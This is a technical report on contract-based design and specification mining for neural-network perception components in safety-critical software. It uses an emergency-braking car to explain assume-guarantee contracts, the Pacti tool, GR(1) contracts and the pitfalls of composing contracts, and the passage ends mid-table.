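# Contract-based design and specification mining for machine-learning components in safety-critical software

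## Contracts, learned components and the missing specification

Contract-based design builds systems from components that each have a contract, which consists of an assumption about the component's environment and a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. Engineers use it for safety-critical software, such as the software in cars and aircraft, because it lets them build a safety argument for a whole system from separate arguments about its parts. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, are hard to fit into this method. A neural network that interprets camera images, for example, usually has no specification to put into a contract, unlike a braking routine, which a programmer normally writes from one. Specification mining can supply a specification by inferring a formal statement of behaviour from recordings, data, code or a trained model. Engineers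 can also work out a specification from what the rest of the system needs the network to do.

### A braking system in three components

In a simple example, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the latest camera image. When an estimate first falls below a threshold of 30 metres, a controller commands full braking and maintains the command until the car stops. The brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The network, controller and brakes are the components, and each component's interface is its list of inputs and outputs. The controller's interface includes the distance estimate but not the image, so the controller responds to a wrong estimate as it would to a correct one.

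A car with speed v and constant deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 400/16 = 25 metres. The safe states are therefore those in which the true distance is at least v²/16. Under full braking, the true distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts to brake inside this set of states stays inside it. An invariant is a set of states that a system never leaves once inside, and finding one is a standard way to prove safety. For the whole car, though, the safe set is an invariant only if braking always starts in time, which depends on the network.

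A trace is a recorded sequence of a system's inputs, outputs and states over time. Here is an invented example for this car, with the images left out.

| Time (s) | True distance (m) | Estimate (m) | Speed (m/s) | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 20.0 | no |
| 0.1 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 20.0 | no |
| 0.2 | 29.0 | 30.6 | 20.0 | no |
| 0.3 | 27.0 | 28.9 | 20.0 | yes |
| 0.4 | 25.0 | 26.1 | 19.2 | yes |

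At 0.2 seconds the obstacle was already nearer than 30 metres, but the estimate was too high, so braking began one reading late. The car still stopped 2 metres short of the obstacle. The column of true distances is the ground truth, the actual state of the world against which engineers compare a perception module's estimates. They can measure these distances with other instruments on a test track, but don't have them in ordinary driving. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists the absence of ground truth during operation among the problems specific to monitoring perception.

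Each component can now have a contract. For the brakes, the assumption might be a dry road and sound tyres, and the guarantee might be a deceleration of at least 8 metres per second squared on command. For the network, the assumption might be daylight, dry weather and a clean lens, and the guarantee might be that the distance estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than a stated number of metres. These assumptions draw on the car's operational design domain (ODD), the road types, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work.

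*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as a pair of logical formulas about traces, an assumption and a guarantee. A trace satisfies the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee. A drive through heavy rain therefore satisfies the network's contract whatever the network estimated, because the contract assumes dry weather. An engineer can make any component meet its contract by assuming enough, so the assumption needs as much scrutiny as the guarantee. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between what someone has proved about a model and what holds for the deployed system. The figure of 25 metres, for example, depends on an assumption about braking. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop,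 even though the proof is still correct.

### From procedures to physical systems

The pairing began with single programs. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition.

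Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3). The equation x = r + y × q holds at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it, so it holds after any number of passes. As with the set of safe distances, nobody has to examine the steps one by one.

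Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. A triple describes only the results of a program that does, and a brake controller, which runs for as long as the car does, has no final result to describe. The method also depends on stating what a program is intended to do, and applies only "if these intentions can be described rigorously" as assertions about the values of variables. This is possible for division, but the whole difficulty with an image network is describing its intended behavior in this way.

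Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned pre- and postconditions into a practical design method, which the programming language Eiffel supports directly. He modelled it on commercial contracts. In his example, a client in Paris gives a courier a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Each side benefits from the other's obligations, and the courier owes nothing if the package is oversized. In software, the caller of a routine must establish the precondition and the routine must establish the postcondition, so a false precondition is a bug in the caller and a false postcondition is a bug in the routine.

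Meyer contrasted contracts with defensive programming, in which programmers check every condition everywhere in case someone else forgot. Redundant checks add code, which creates more places for errors. A contract assigns responsibility for each condition to only one party.

The division of responsibility also applies to the car. If the network's contract assumes clear weather and the network overestimates in fog, the fault lies with whatever allowed the car to keep driving in fog. Meyer's rule that a violation during execution is always the sign of a bug applies less well. A trained network normally has some rate of error even when all its code is correct, so there is no faulty line for a programmer to repair.

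Embedded systems, in which software controls physical equipment, needed contracts that specify behaviour over time. As part of the European project SPEEDS, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed a mathematical model in which a component has a set of contracts for different functional and non-functional aspects of its behaviour. Contracts thus grew, as Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe it, from a way to formally specify software into a central philosophy of systems engineering.

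*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), the theory's standard reference, describes the same development. Pre- and postconditions suit programs that execute commands one after another. Programs that run at the same time and share variables need further conditions on how they may interfere with each other. Most contract theories for reactive systems (which respond continuously to their surroundings) and cyber-physical systems (which join computers to physical processes) date from the 2000s. The monograph also sets out the operations engineers use to compare and combine contracts.

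The industrial motive for contracts came from the supply chain. A carmaker may buy the camera unit from one firm and the brakes from another, and has to make them work together. The monograph reproduces market research from 2008 in which 63% of the automotive tasks in system integration, test and verification ran late, a higher share than for any other design task listed. It attributes many failures between firms to incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a supplier's part would have to work. A contract requires the firms to state those conditions, but the camera unit's supplier can complete only the parts of the contract that someone knows how to write down.

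### Why the network has no specification

Distance is a comparatively easy case because an instrument can measure it. Suppose the network must also report whether the obstacle is a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) gives a usable definition of a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. However, this definition is not written in terms of pixel values, which are the network's input.

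Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to close that gap with ordinary logic and recorded where the attempt fails. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very probably a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair with one arm hidden is also a pedestrian. Being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is necessary but far from sufficient. The formula for the standing figure also relies on "leg", "arm" and "head", which are as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal to use driving simulators in verification, points out the circularity, since a faultless method of reading the number and position of pedestrians from an image would already have solved the problem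 for which engineers wanted the network.

Engineers also cannot list the correct output for every possible input. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, count 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, represents the perception task as a mathematical function from inputs to correct outputs and the component as a function meant to approximate it. In practice, engineers know the first function only at those images for which somebody has supplied the answer.

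Those labelled images are the training data, which Salay and Czarnecki argue is not a specification. A specification covers every case of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it and may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a representative sample contains few of them. Training also does not verify the network, because it fits the network to the same examples that would be used to check it.

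Without a specification, many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, become unusable. Salay and Czarnecki scored how many remain usable, giving more weight to those the standard highly recommends. About half do in each category (0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing), on the generous assumption that people can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the score for testing is 0.97, while verification falls to 0.26. A typical image network lacks both a specification and a readable implementation.

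The specification is missing because of the nature of the problem, not because of careless engineering. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the ability to work without an explicit specification as a virtue of deep learning algorithms, because it suits them to problems that nobody can specify in detail. If someone could write the rule for recognizing pedestrians, a programmer could implement it and the network would be unnecessary.

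Researchers often verify properties of networks that can be stated without specifying what an image shows. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that most results concern either local robustness or the range of possible outputs. A network is locally robust if small changes to an input leave its output the same. These properties are useful, but they are a poor proxy for safety here. A network that overestimates every distance by 10 metres can be perfectly robust and still cause the car to hit an obstacle.

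Partial specifications work better. Salay and Czarnecki define one as a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy but that does not determine every output. For example, moving a pedestrian sideways within the picture should not change the classification. For the braking car, a mirror image of the scene should yield the same distance. Developers can use these constraints to check data, guide training, verify the finished network or monitor it on the road, but most of the network's behaviour remains unspecified.

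Recent work has mostly stopped looking for a complete specification of the network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, assume that nobody can completely specify or analyse such systems at the level of the model. They instead place contracts at the interfaces, where the assumptions include sensor quality, weather and the ODD, and the guarantees cover properties of the output, including its uncertainty. The distance guarantee above already has this form, since it relates an estimate to a true distance without referring to pixels.

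Researchers do not yet routinely write down such conditions. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of the guarantee labels. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels, and explicit assumptions about neural networks were even rarer, including in systems that contained one.

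### Two ways to supply the contract

One answer is to derive the contract from the system's requirements. In the example, the car covers 2 metres between readings. If the controller does not brake at one reading, the true distance at the next must still be at least 25 metres, so the controller has to brake at every reading where the true distance is below 27. It brakes whenever the estimate is below 30, so an estimate that exceeds the true distance by no more than 3 metres is good enough. An estimate that is too low only makes the car brake early, which may bother the driver behind but does not cause this collision. This derivation gives a precise guarantee using only the properties of the brakes and the controller, with no image data, but it does not show whether the network meets that guarantee.

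The other answer is to mine the contract from data. Engineers record drives on which they also measure the true distance, then look for a statement about the network's estimates that held throughout. They might find that in daylight the estimate was never more than 2.2 metres too high. This evidence is about the actual network, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the statement is one the car needs. The objection to training sets still applies, though less strongly. A mined rule covers unlimited cases, as a specification should, but the evidence for it is a finite sample.

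A mined bound of 2.2 metres is within the derived bound of 3 metres. If the mined bound were 4 metres, the engineers would have to retrain the network, raise the braking threshold to 31 metres or exclude the conditions that produced the large errors.

### How much work had joined the two fields

*A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) was published in May 2025 but is based on a search dated 10 July 2023. The search of the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and DBLP returned 1,221 records, or 1,077 after duplicates were removed. Successive rounds of voting on titles, abstracts and full texts, followed by the exclusion criteria, reduced these to 288. Of these, 23 dealt with uncertain or stochastic components. Two dealt with learned components. Naik and Nuzzo (2020) wrote about robustness contracts for systems with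 neural networks, and Guissouma and co-authors (2023) wrote about checking updated models against safety contracts.

Two in 288 is a low count, given that the ACM and IEEE queries included "neural network", "machine learning" and "deep learning" among the accepted terms. It is good evidence that, by mid-2023, people who wrote about contract-based design under that name had written very little about learned components.

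It is much weaker evidence about how much work on specifying such components existed. Every query required "contract based design", "design by contract" or "assume guarantee", so the search could easily miss a paper that bounded a perception network's errors without using any of these terms. The two papers do not include a 2018 white paper in which Păsăreanu and colleagues described an emergency braking system with an image network as one of its components. They split the requirement that the car stop within three seconds of a red light into one contract for the network and one for the rest of the system. This was two years before the date Okumus and colleagues give for the first contract-based solutions for learned components.

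More than a third of the 288 studies propose solutions that nobody had yet implemented or validated, and almost none report practical experience, so the number of studies does not measure use in industry either.

The count is also more than three years old. *ScenicProver*, the agenda of Zheng and colleagues, and *CUBICS* (2026) all appeared after the search. *CUBICS* gives a machine-learning component a separate safety contract for each situation in its ODD, based on factors such as rain, wind and time of day. It expresses belief in each guarantee as a probability, which developers refine as evidence accumulates. The evaluation covers individual components, and *CUBICS* leaves the use of composed contracts across several components to future work.

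## Writing contracts and composing them

To combine the contracts of a network, a controller and a set of brakes, engineers need a definition of a contract that they can calculate with. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) starts from sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of every variable in the system, which for the braking car means the images, estimates, commands, speeds and true distances over one drive. A component is the set of behaviours that can occur with that component in place. The set for the brakes contains every history in which the car slows properly after a command, whatever the images look like. Connecting two components means taking the intersection of their sets, since a history of the whole system has to be possible for both.

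A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are, like components, sets of behaviours. A component E is an environment for the contract if E ⊆ A. The environment of a component is everything outside it, including the other components. A component M is an implementation of the contract if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E. Since A is the largest environment, engineers need only check that M ∩ A ⊆ G, which means that every behaviour of M lies inside G or outside A.

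Two contracts have the same environments and implementations if their guarantees differ only where their shared assumption fails. To write such contracts the same way, theorists replace G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is everything outside A, and call the result the saturated or canonical form. The network's guarantee then becomes "the estimate is accurate, or the conditions are not daylight, dry weather and a clean lens". Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) note in *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that saturation leaves the set of acceptable behaviours unchanged. Saturation also makes the formulas for combining contracts much shorter.

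### The operations

For saturated contracts C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′), the main operations are these.

| Operation | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, C ≤ C′ | A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′ | C can replace C′, because it assumes no more and guarantees no less |
| Composition, C ∥ C′ | ((A ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(G ∩ G′), G ∩ G′) | Two connected components deliver both guarantees, and their surroundings must supply any assumption that the components do not supply to each other |
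| Conjunction, C ∧ C′ | (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′) | One component delivers each guarantee whenever the matching assumption holds |
| Merging, C • C′ | (A ∩ A′, (G ∩ G′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ A′)) | One component delivers both guarantees when both assumptions hold |
| Quotient, C / C′ | (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)) | A missing component may rely on the system's assumption and the existing part's guarantee, and must deliver the system's guarantee and the existing part's assumption |

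Refinement covers the case where a supplier offers a better part than the contract requires. A contract that guarantees accuracy to 1.5 metres in daylight and at dusk refines one that guarantees 2 metres in daylight alone. So does a contract that guarantees 2 metres in daylight and 4 metres at dusk, although its guarantee looks weaker. The daylight contract sets no limit on error at dusk, and saturation writes this into its guarantee before the two contracts are compared.

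Conjunction and merging both combine contracts for a single component, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Suppose the network has one contract for daylight and another, with a looser error bound, for night. Their conjunction assumes that it is day or night and applies the matching bound. Their merger assumes that it is both at once, which never happens, so any component would satisfy it. Merging suits requirements that apply together, such as an accuracy contract that assumes a clean lens and a timing contract that assumes a cool processor.

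The formula for composition is the least obvious. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli derive it from two conditions. An implementation of one contract, connected to an implementation of the other, must implement the composed contract. Each implementation, placed in any environment of the composed contract, must also provide an environment that meets the other's assumption. The composed contract is the strictest one that satisfies both conditions. The term ¬(G ∩ G′) means that the composed contract need not assume what one component already guarantees to the other. If the controller assumes a new estimate every 0.1 seconds and the network guarantees one, the car's surroundings do not have to provide it.

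Composition also preserves refinement. If a developer retrains the network and its new contract refines the old one, the new composed contract refines the old composed contract, so nobody has to repeat the analysis of the controller and brakes. This is the main reason to use contracts with components that change as often as networks do.

### Contracts for the braking car

In the opening example, the brakes worked at full strength the instant the controller commanded them. From here on, the car has weaker brakes that take time to respond, and its controller compensates by braking earlier. The car still approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and takes a reading every 0.1 seconds.

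| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Daylight, dry weather, clean lens | An estimate every 0.1 s, within 2 m of the true distance |
| Controller | A new estimate every 0.1 s | A full braking command from the first estimate of 50 m or less until the car stops |
| Brakes | Dry road, sound tyres, speed of at most 20 m/s at the command | Deceleration of at least 6 m/s², starting no later than 0.5 s after the command, until the car stops |

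After the command, the car covers at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while they slow it, or 43.3 metres in all. At the last reading before the command, the estimate was above 50 metres, so the true distance was above 48. The car then travelled 2 metres before the next reading, so the command comes at a true distance of at least 46 metres. The car therefore stops with about 2.7 metres to spare.

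Most of the composed contract follows directly from the table. Its assumption includes daylight, dry weather, a clean lens, a dry road, sound tyres and the speed. It leaves out the controller's assumption because the network's guarantee satisfies it. But the calculation also assumed that the obstacle was stationary and at least 46 metres away when the network first reported it, and neither condition appears in any of the three contracts. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, all three components can meet their contracts and the car will still hit the pedestrian at 12.6 metres per second. The composed contract has to include both conditions in its assumption, and someone then has to decide whether the roads in the car's ODD satisfy them.

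### How Pacti removes internal variables

An engineer can do this by hand for three components. For larger systems, the University of Michigan's Complex Engineering Systems Laboratory offers Pacti, an open-source Python package. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (*Pacti*, 2023) wrote it because applying the formulas in the table literally produces results that grow longer with each operation and refer to variables inside the system.

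Their simplest example has two buffers in series. The first has input i and output o, assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second has input o and output o′, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. The literal composition contains conditions on o, which a user of the finished circuit neither sees nor controls. Pacti therefore allows assumptions to mention only a component's inputs, and guarantees to mention only its inputs and outputs. To eliminate o from the assumptions, it looks for a condition on i that, together with o ≤ i, implies o ≤ 1. To eliminate o from the guarantees, it combines o′ ≤ o with o ≤ i. The resulting contract assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. The car's estimate can be eliminated in the same way. If e is the estimate and d the true distance, then e > 50 and e ≤ d + 2 together imply d > 48.

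These steps generally give a contract slightly different from the exact composition. Composition yields the strictest contract that the connected system satisfies. The system also satisfies any looser contract, so Pacti can safely loosen the result to eliminate the internal variables. A quotient is the loosest contract that suffices for a missing part, so Pacti tightens it instead. In another of the paper's examples, the whole system must turn an input i of at most 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1. An existing part accepts i ≤ 2 and produces o ≤ 2i. Pacti's quotient lets the missing part assume o ≤ 2 and requires it to produce an output of at most o + 1. The same operation can produce requirements for an object detector from the contracts of the vehicle and its controllers.

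Pacti also simplifies the refinement test. The direct definition uses complements such as ¬A, which take a lot of computation to expand when a contract is a long list of requirements. Incer and colleagues prove that comparing the guarantees only where A′ holds gives the same answer.

When no composition exists, Pacti reports an error, which can be as useful as a result. In a circuit with two adders, it reported that one adder's guarantees did not meet the other's assumptions. The cause was a possible overflow. The inputs 3.875 and 7.75 add up to 11.625, whose whole part needs four binary digits, and the circuit had only three.

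Composed bounds tend to be pessimistic because each contract allows for its own worst case, and the worst cases need not occur together. For a small digital filter, composition gave a maximum error of 0.769, while trying every combination of inputs gave 0.688. The car's 2.7 metres likewise combines the largest overestimate, the worst-timed reading and the slowest permitted brakes.

The 2023 version of Pacti calculated what follows if every component satisfies its contract, but did not check whether they do. The network's 2-metre figure is therefore a premise of the calculation, and the quality of the evidence for it does not affect the result.

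### What each language costs

The sets in the theory can be infinite, so a tool needs a language to describe them. Richer languages can describe more systems, but tools can automate less of the work.

The first version of Pacti accepted only linear inequalities, for which fast methods exist. These suffice for the car at a fixed speed, but when the speed v varies, the stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/12, which is not linear. An engineer could replace the curve with a straight line above it, such as 2.17v for speeds up to 20 metres per second. The line is almost exact at 20, but at 10 metres per second it gives 21.7 metres when the car needs 13.3, so a controller built on it would brake more than 8 metres too soon. Linear inequalities also make either/or requirements awkward to express. To keep robots on a grid from occupying the same cell, Incer and colleagues had to split the requirement into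 four separate contracts for each pair of robots.

Inequalities of this kind have no built-in way to express time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", which apply to a sequence of discrete steps. With readings every 0.1 seconds, the brakes' 0.5-second delay becomes five steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) is the most natural language for the brakes' contract because it describes real-valued signals over time and can state the delay directly: whenever a braking command begins, deceleration reaches 6 metres per second squared within 0.5 seconds and stays there until the speed is zero.

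*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) explains that automation for temporal contracts has mostly been used for checking. A designer proposes contracts for the parts, and a tool such as OCRA or AGREE checks that together they refine the contract for the whole. Work on STL contracts has aimed to verify systems or generate controllers for them. Neither approach calculates the contract of a connected system, or of a missing part, in terms of its interface alone.

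*ScenicProver* is more expressive. Its contracts combine temporal logic with arbitrary expressions from the simulation language Scenic, and they can hold with a stated probability. Pacti carries out many of the operations, but the proof that an emergency braking system keeps its distance involved nonlinear arithmetic with rounding. That theory is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every question in it. *ScenicProver*'s developers wrote the proofs by hand in the proof assistant Lean, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. *ScenicProver* generates the theorem statements from the contracts, and Lean checks each proof and would reject a faulty one. AI has thus made expressive languages much easier to use. People still need to read the contracts, because Lean will accept a correct proof about a contract that fails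 to account for pedestrians.

### Contracts over time: GR(1)

Narter and colleagues extend Pacti to Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a part of temporal logic. A GR(1) assumption or guarantee has up to three kinds of clause. Initial clauses describe the start ("the controller starts with the brakes off"). Invariant clauses hold at every step ("a braking car that is still moving brakes at the next step too"). Liveness clauses describe events that must recur forever ("the camera delivers a fresh image infinitely often").

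Eliminating a variable is harder in temporal logic, because its value can change at every step. Let φ be the formula that contains an unwanted variable y, and let Γ be the other contracts' constraints on y. If φ is an assumption, the tool needs a condition without y that implies φ whenever Γ holds. The weakest such condition is ∀y (Γ ⇒ φ). If φ is a guarantee, the tool needs a consequence of Γ and φ without y, and the strongest is ∃y (Γ ∧ φ). These exact answers may not be GR(1) formulas. For example, suppose the unwanted variable is p, which is true infinitely often, and an assumption requires p and s to be true together infinitely often. If p can follow any such pattern, the only way to ensure this is for s to become true at some point and stay true forever, and GR(1) has no clause for that condition.

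Narter and colleagues approximate the answer so that it is always in GR(1) form. They let each clause refer only to a fixed number of future steps. The value of y at each step then becomes a separate ordinary variable, and a standard solver can eliminate these variables from a finite formula. The method treats the initial, invariant and liveness clauses separately, which can lose information that depends on several of them. The results are always safe, but a computed composition may guarantee less than the system delivers, and a computed quotient may require more of the missing part than necessary.

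Tests on random problems found no unsound result in 16,000 classifications. On the nontrivial problems, the answer was exact in 78.6% of cases for guarantees but only 35.3% for assumptions. If the tool returns a surprisingly demanding assumption, the cause may therefore be the approximation rather than the design.

The new method's running time depends mainly on how many variables it must eliminate. On one family of Boolean problems, the time rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than ten minutes. With real-valued variables and linear arithmetic, eight took less than 0.8 seconds. An exact method based on automata was faster with many variables, but its time rose from 0.003 seconds with one liveness clause to more than 300 seconds with six. The new method took no more than 0.36 seconds with up to eight liveness clauses.

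The main demonstration is an emergency braking system. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and commands a speed. One second later, the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 metres per second of the command. A third component predicts the remaining distance. Distances up to 10 metres count as urgent, those from 10 to 15 metres as a warning, and those beyond 15 metres as clear.

Composition produced an assumption that none of the component contracts contained. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 metres per second. In clear conditions the supervisor may command any speed, in metres per second, from a tenth to a fifth of the distance in metres, so at 17 metres it may command as little as 1.7. The composed contract therefore assumes that conditions are clear only at 20 metres or more, which rules out every distance between 15 and 20.

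Pacti automatically found a real conflict between two specifications that each look reasonable. However, under the composed contract's own bounds, a car 20 metres from the obstacle in clear conditions will still be at least 15.5 metres away one second later. A car that keeps approaching a stationary obstacle must therefore have at least one reading between 15 and 20 metres. That reading breaks the contract's new assumption, so the contract guarantees nothing for the drive. Accepting the assumption would make the mathematics consistent but exclude the situation the system is meant to handle. It is more sensible to change the supervisor so that it never commands less than 2 metres per second in clear conditions.

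The quotient in the same study is easier to use. Given the vehicle's contract and a requirement to keep 1 metre clear over the next second, Pacti calculated that the supervisor must never command a speed above d − 1.5, where d is the distance in metres. The 1.5 is the 1 metre of clearance plus half a metre for the vehicle's error in following commands. Pacti took 0.93 seconds to compute both the quotient and the composition.

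The example is less demanding than the car in this report's table, since its commands never exceed 6 metres per second and its safety requirement covers only the next second. The car at 20 metres per second needs 3.8 seconds to stop, or about 38 readings. A formula covering that period would need a separate copy of each variable for every reading, and the computation required grows with the number of copies.

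### Circular assumptions

Suppose the network's accuracy contract also assumes a speed of at most 20 metres per second, because faster driving blurs the images, and a cruise controller guarantees to keep the speed within that limit if the distance estimates are accurate. Each component's guarantee appears to satisfy the other's assumption, but both assumptions can be false without either component breaking its contract. This happens if, for example, the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the distance estimates are 10 metres too high.

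Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, describe this problem from their experience of verifying computer chips. Engineers usually check module A while assuming the properties of module B, then check B while assuming those of A. The paper warns that this is unsound in general. Kenneth McMillan's rule fixes the problem by ordering the argument in time. Engineers prove that all the properties hold at the start, and that each holds at step n if the others held at all earlier steps. For the car, they would show that the estimates are accurate at one reading if the speed was within the limit up to the reading before, and likewise for the speed. If the car starts at or below 20 metres per second with accurate estimates, neither condition can be the first to fail, so both always hold.

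The repair fails if the two properties depend on each other within the same step. Chip verification tools warn about such loops in the circuit, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the tools do not warn when the loop comes from how the properties are written. The common practice is also unsound for liveness. If each of two modules guarantees that it will eventually act provided the other does, both can wait forever. Pacti's 2023 algorithm avoids the issue by returning an error when two components drive each other's inputs and the assumptions of both depend on those inputs. This is safe but restrictive, since almost every control system has a feedback loop.

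### Contracts that hold for the wrong reason

A contract holds automatically wherever its assumption fails, as it did on the drive through heavy rain. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) identifies the contract whose assumption no behaviour meets as the top of the refinement order, which means that every other contract refines it. The merger of the daylight and night contracts is an example. A tool will correctly report that the network satisfies this merger, so engineers should check that at least one realistic drive meets the assumption of any contract they compute.

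Yu and colleagues found a less obvious version, in which the assumption is fine but the component cannot operate under it. In their example, a system must accept any input x of at least 2 and produce y = 4x. It consists of two parts that each double their input. A supplier then refines the first part's contract by widening its assumption and strengthening its guarantee to "z = 2x and x < 1". By the formula, this is a valid refinement. But the added clause restricts the input, which the part does not control, and no behaviour satisfies both x < 1 and x ≥ 2. The part therefore has no behaviours in the intended environment, and the empty set is a subset of every guarantee.

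A network supplier could make the same mistake by guaranteeing "an error of at most 2 metres and a clean lens". This is logically stronger than the original guarantee but practically useless, because the network does not clean the lens. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues propose a property called receptiveness, which roughly requires a guarantee to leave some possible behaviour for every input that the assumption admits.

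A component's own failure can also make its assumption false. Agarwal and colleagues describe a module A that sends packets to a module B, which can store eight. A four-bit counter tracks how many B holds. Because of a bug, B sometimes reports removing a packet when it has none, and the counter wraps round from 0 to 15. One step later, this breaks A's guarantee not to overfill the store. When engineers check B, however, they assume that guarantee holds, so the trace that shows the bug cannot continue without violating the assumption. Some commercial tools discard such traces and so report that B is correct.

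The same thing could happen with recorded drives. Suppose the network's contract also assumed that obstacles stay at least 2 metres away, because the camera cannot see anything closer. In normal operation the car always stops outside that range. If the network badly overestimates a distance, the car brakes late and comes within 2 metres, so the drive no longer meets the assumption. An analyst who discards all such drives before testing the contract would discard the one containing the network's error. The analyst should instead test every estimate for which the assumption had held up to that moment.

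### Units, timing and omissions

In Pacti's theory, a variable is a name with a set of possible values, such as the real numbers, and has no unit. If the network outputs distance in feet and the controller is designed for metres, the inequalities still match, but the controller brakes at 50 feet (15.2 metres) instead of 50 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at more than 18 metres per second.

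Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. The network's contract guarantees an estimate within 2 metres of "the true distance", but it does not specify when or from which point on the car that distance is measured. If it is the distance when the camera took the picture, and processing takes 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 metres before the controller issues its command. If it is measured from the camera, and the camera sits 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper is 2 metres closer to the obstacle than the controller's threshold allows for. With only one of these mismatches, the car stops 0.67 metres short of the obstacle, so a test would pass. With both, the car hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second, yet each supplier can show that its component met its contract. A better contract would specify the distance from the front bumper when the controller receives the estimate.

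Composing contracts cannot reveal an interaction that depends on a variable the contracts leave out. The GR(1) study exposed the conflict over slow commands because both contracts mentioned the commanded speed. Hard braking tips the front of a car downwards and tilts the camera towards the road, which may change the distance estimates, but none of the three contracts for the braking car mentions the camera's angle. The omission is harmless at first, because the controller keeps braking whatever the later estimates are. If an engineer then changed the controller to release the brakes when the estimate rises above 50 metres again, to cut short false alarms, the brakes and the network would affect each other, and recomputing the composition would not reveal this loop.

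The operations also depend on engineers knowing which components there are and how they connect. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that contract frameworks apply only to systems with a fixed architecture, whereas the vehicles around a self-driving car come and go. They instead divide driving by situation into following a road, merging and crossing a junction. They design a safe policy for each and prove that switching between the policies is safe under simple conditions. The proof assumes that a separate perception module supplies a map of the surroundings with the positions and speeds of all obstacles, so it doesn't establish how accurate that module has to be.

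## Working out what the learned component must guarantee

Before training a perception module, engineers can calculate how accurate it has to be from the whole system's requirement and the contracts of the other components. In the algebra of contracts, what remains for the learned component to guarantee is called the quotient, the weakest contract that the component must meet.

### The permitted error for the braking car

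The car with the slower brakes needs up to 43.3 metres to stop after the controller's command. The network's contract allowed an error of 2 metres, and the car stopped with about 2.7 metres to spare. Now suppose the error is unknown, and let e be the largest number of metres by which an estimate may exceed the true distance. The controller brakes at an estimate of 50 metres and the car travels 2 metres between readings, so by the same calculation as before it stops in time if

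50 − e − 2 ≥ 43.3

so e can be at most about 4.7 metres.

The limit depends heavily on speed. At v metres per second, the car covers 0.1v metres between readings, 0.5v before the brakes act and v²/12 while they slow it. The general condition is therefore e ≤ 50 − 0.6v − v²/12.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed after the command (m) | Largest permitted overestimate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 35.7 |
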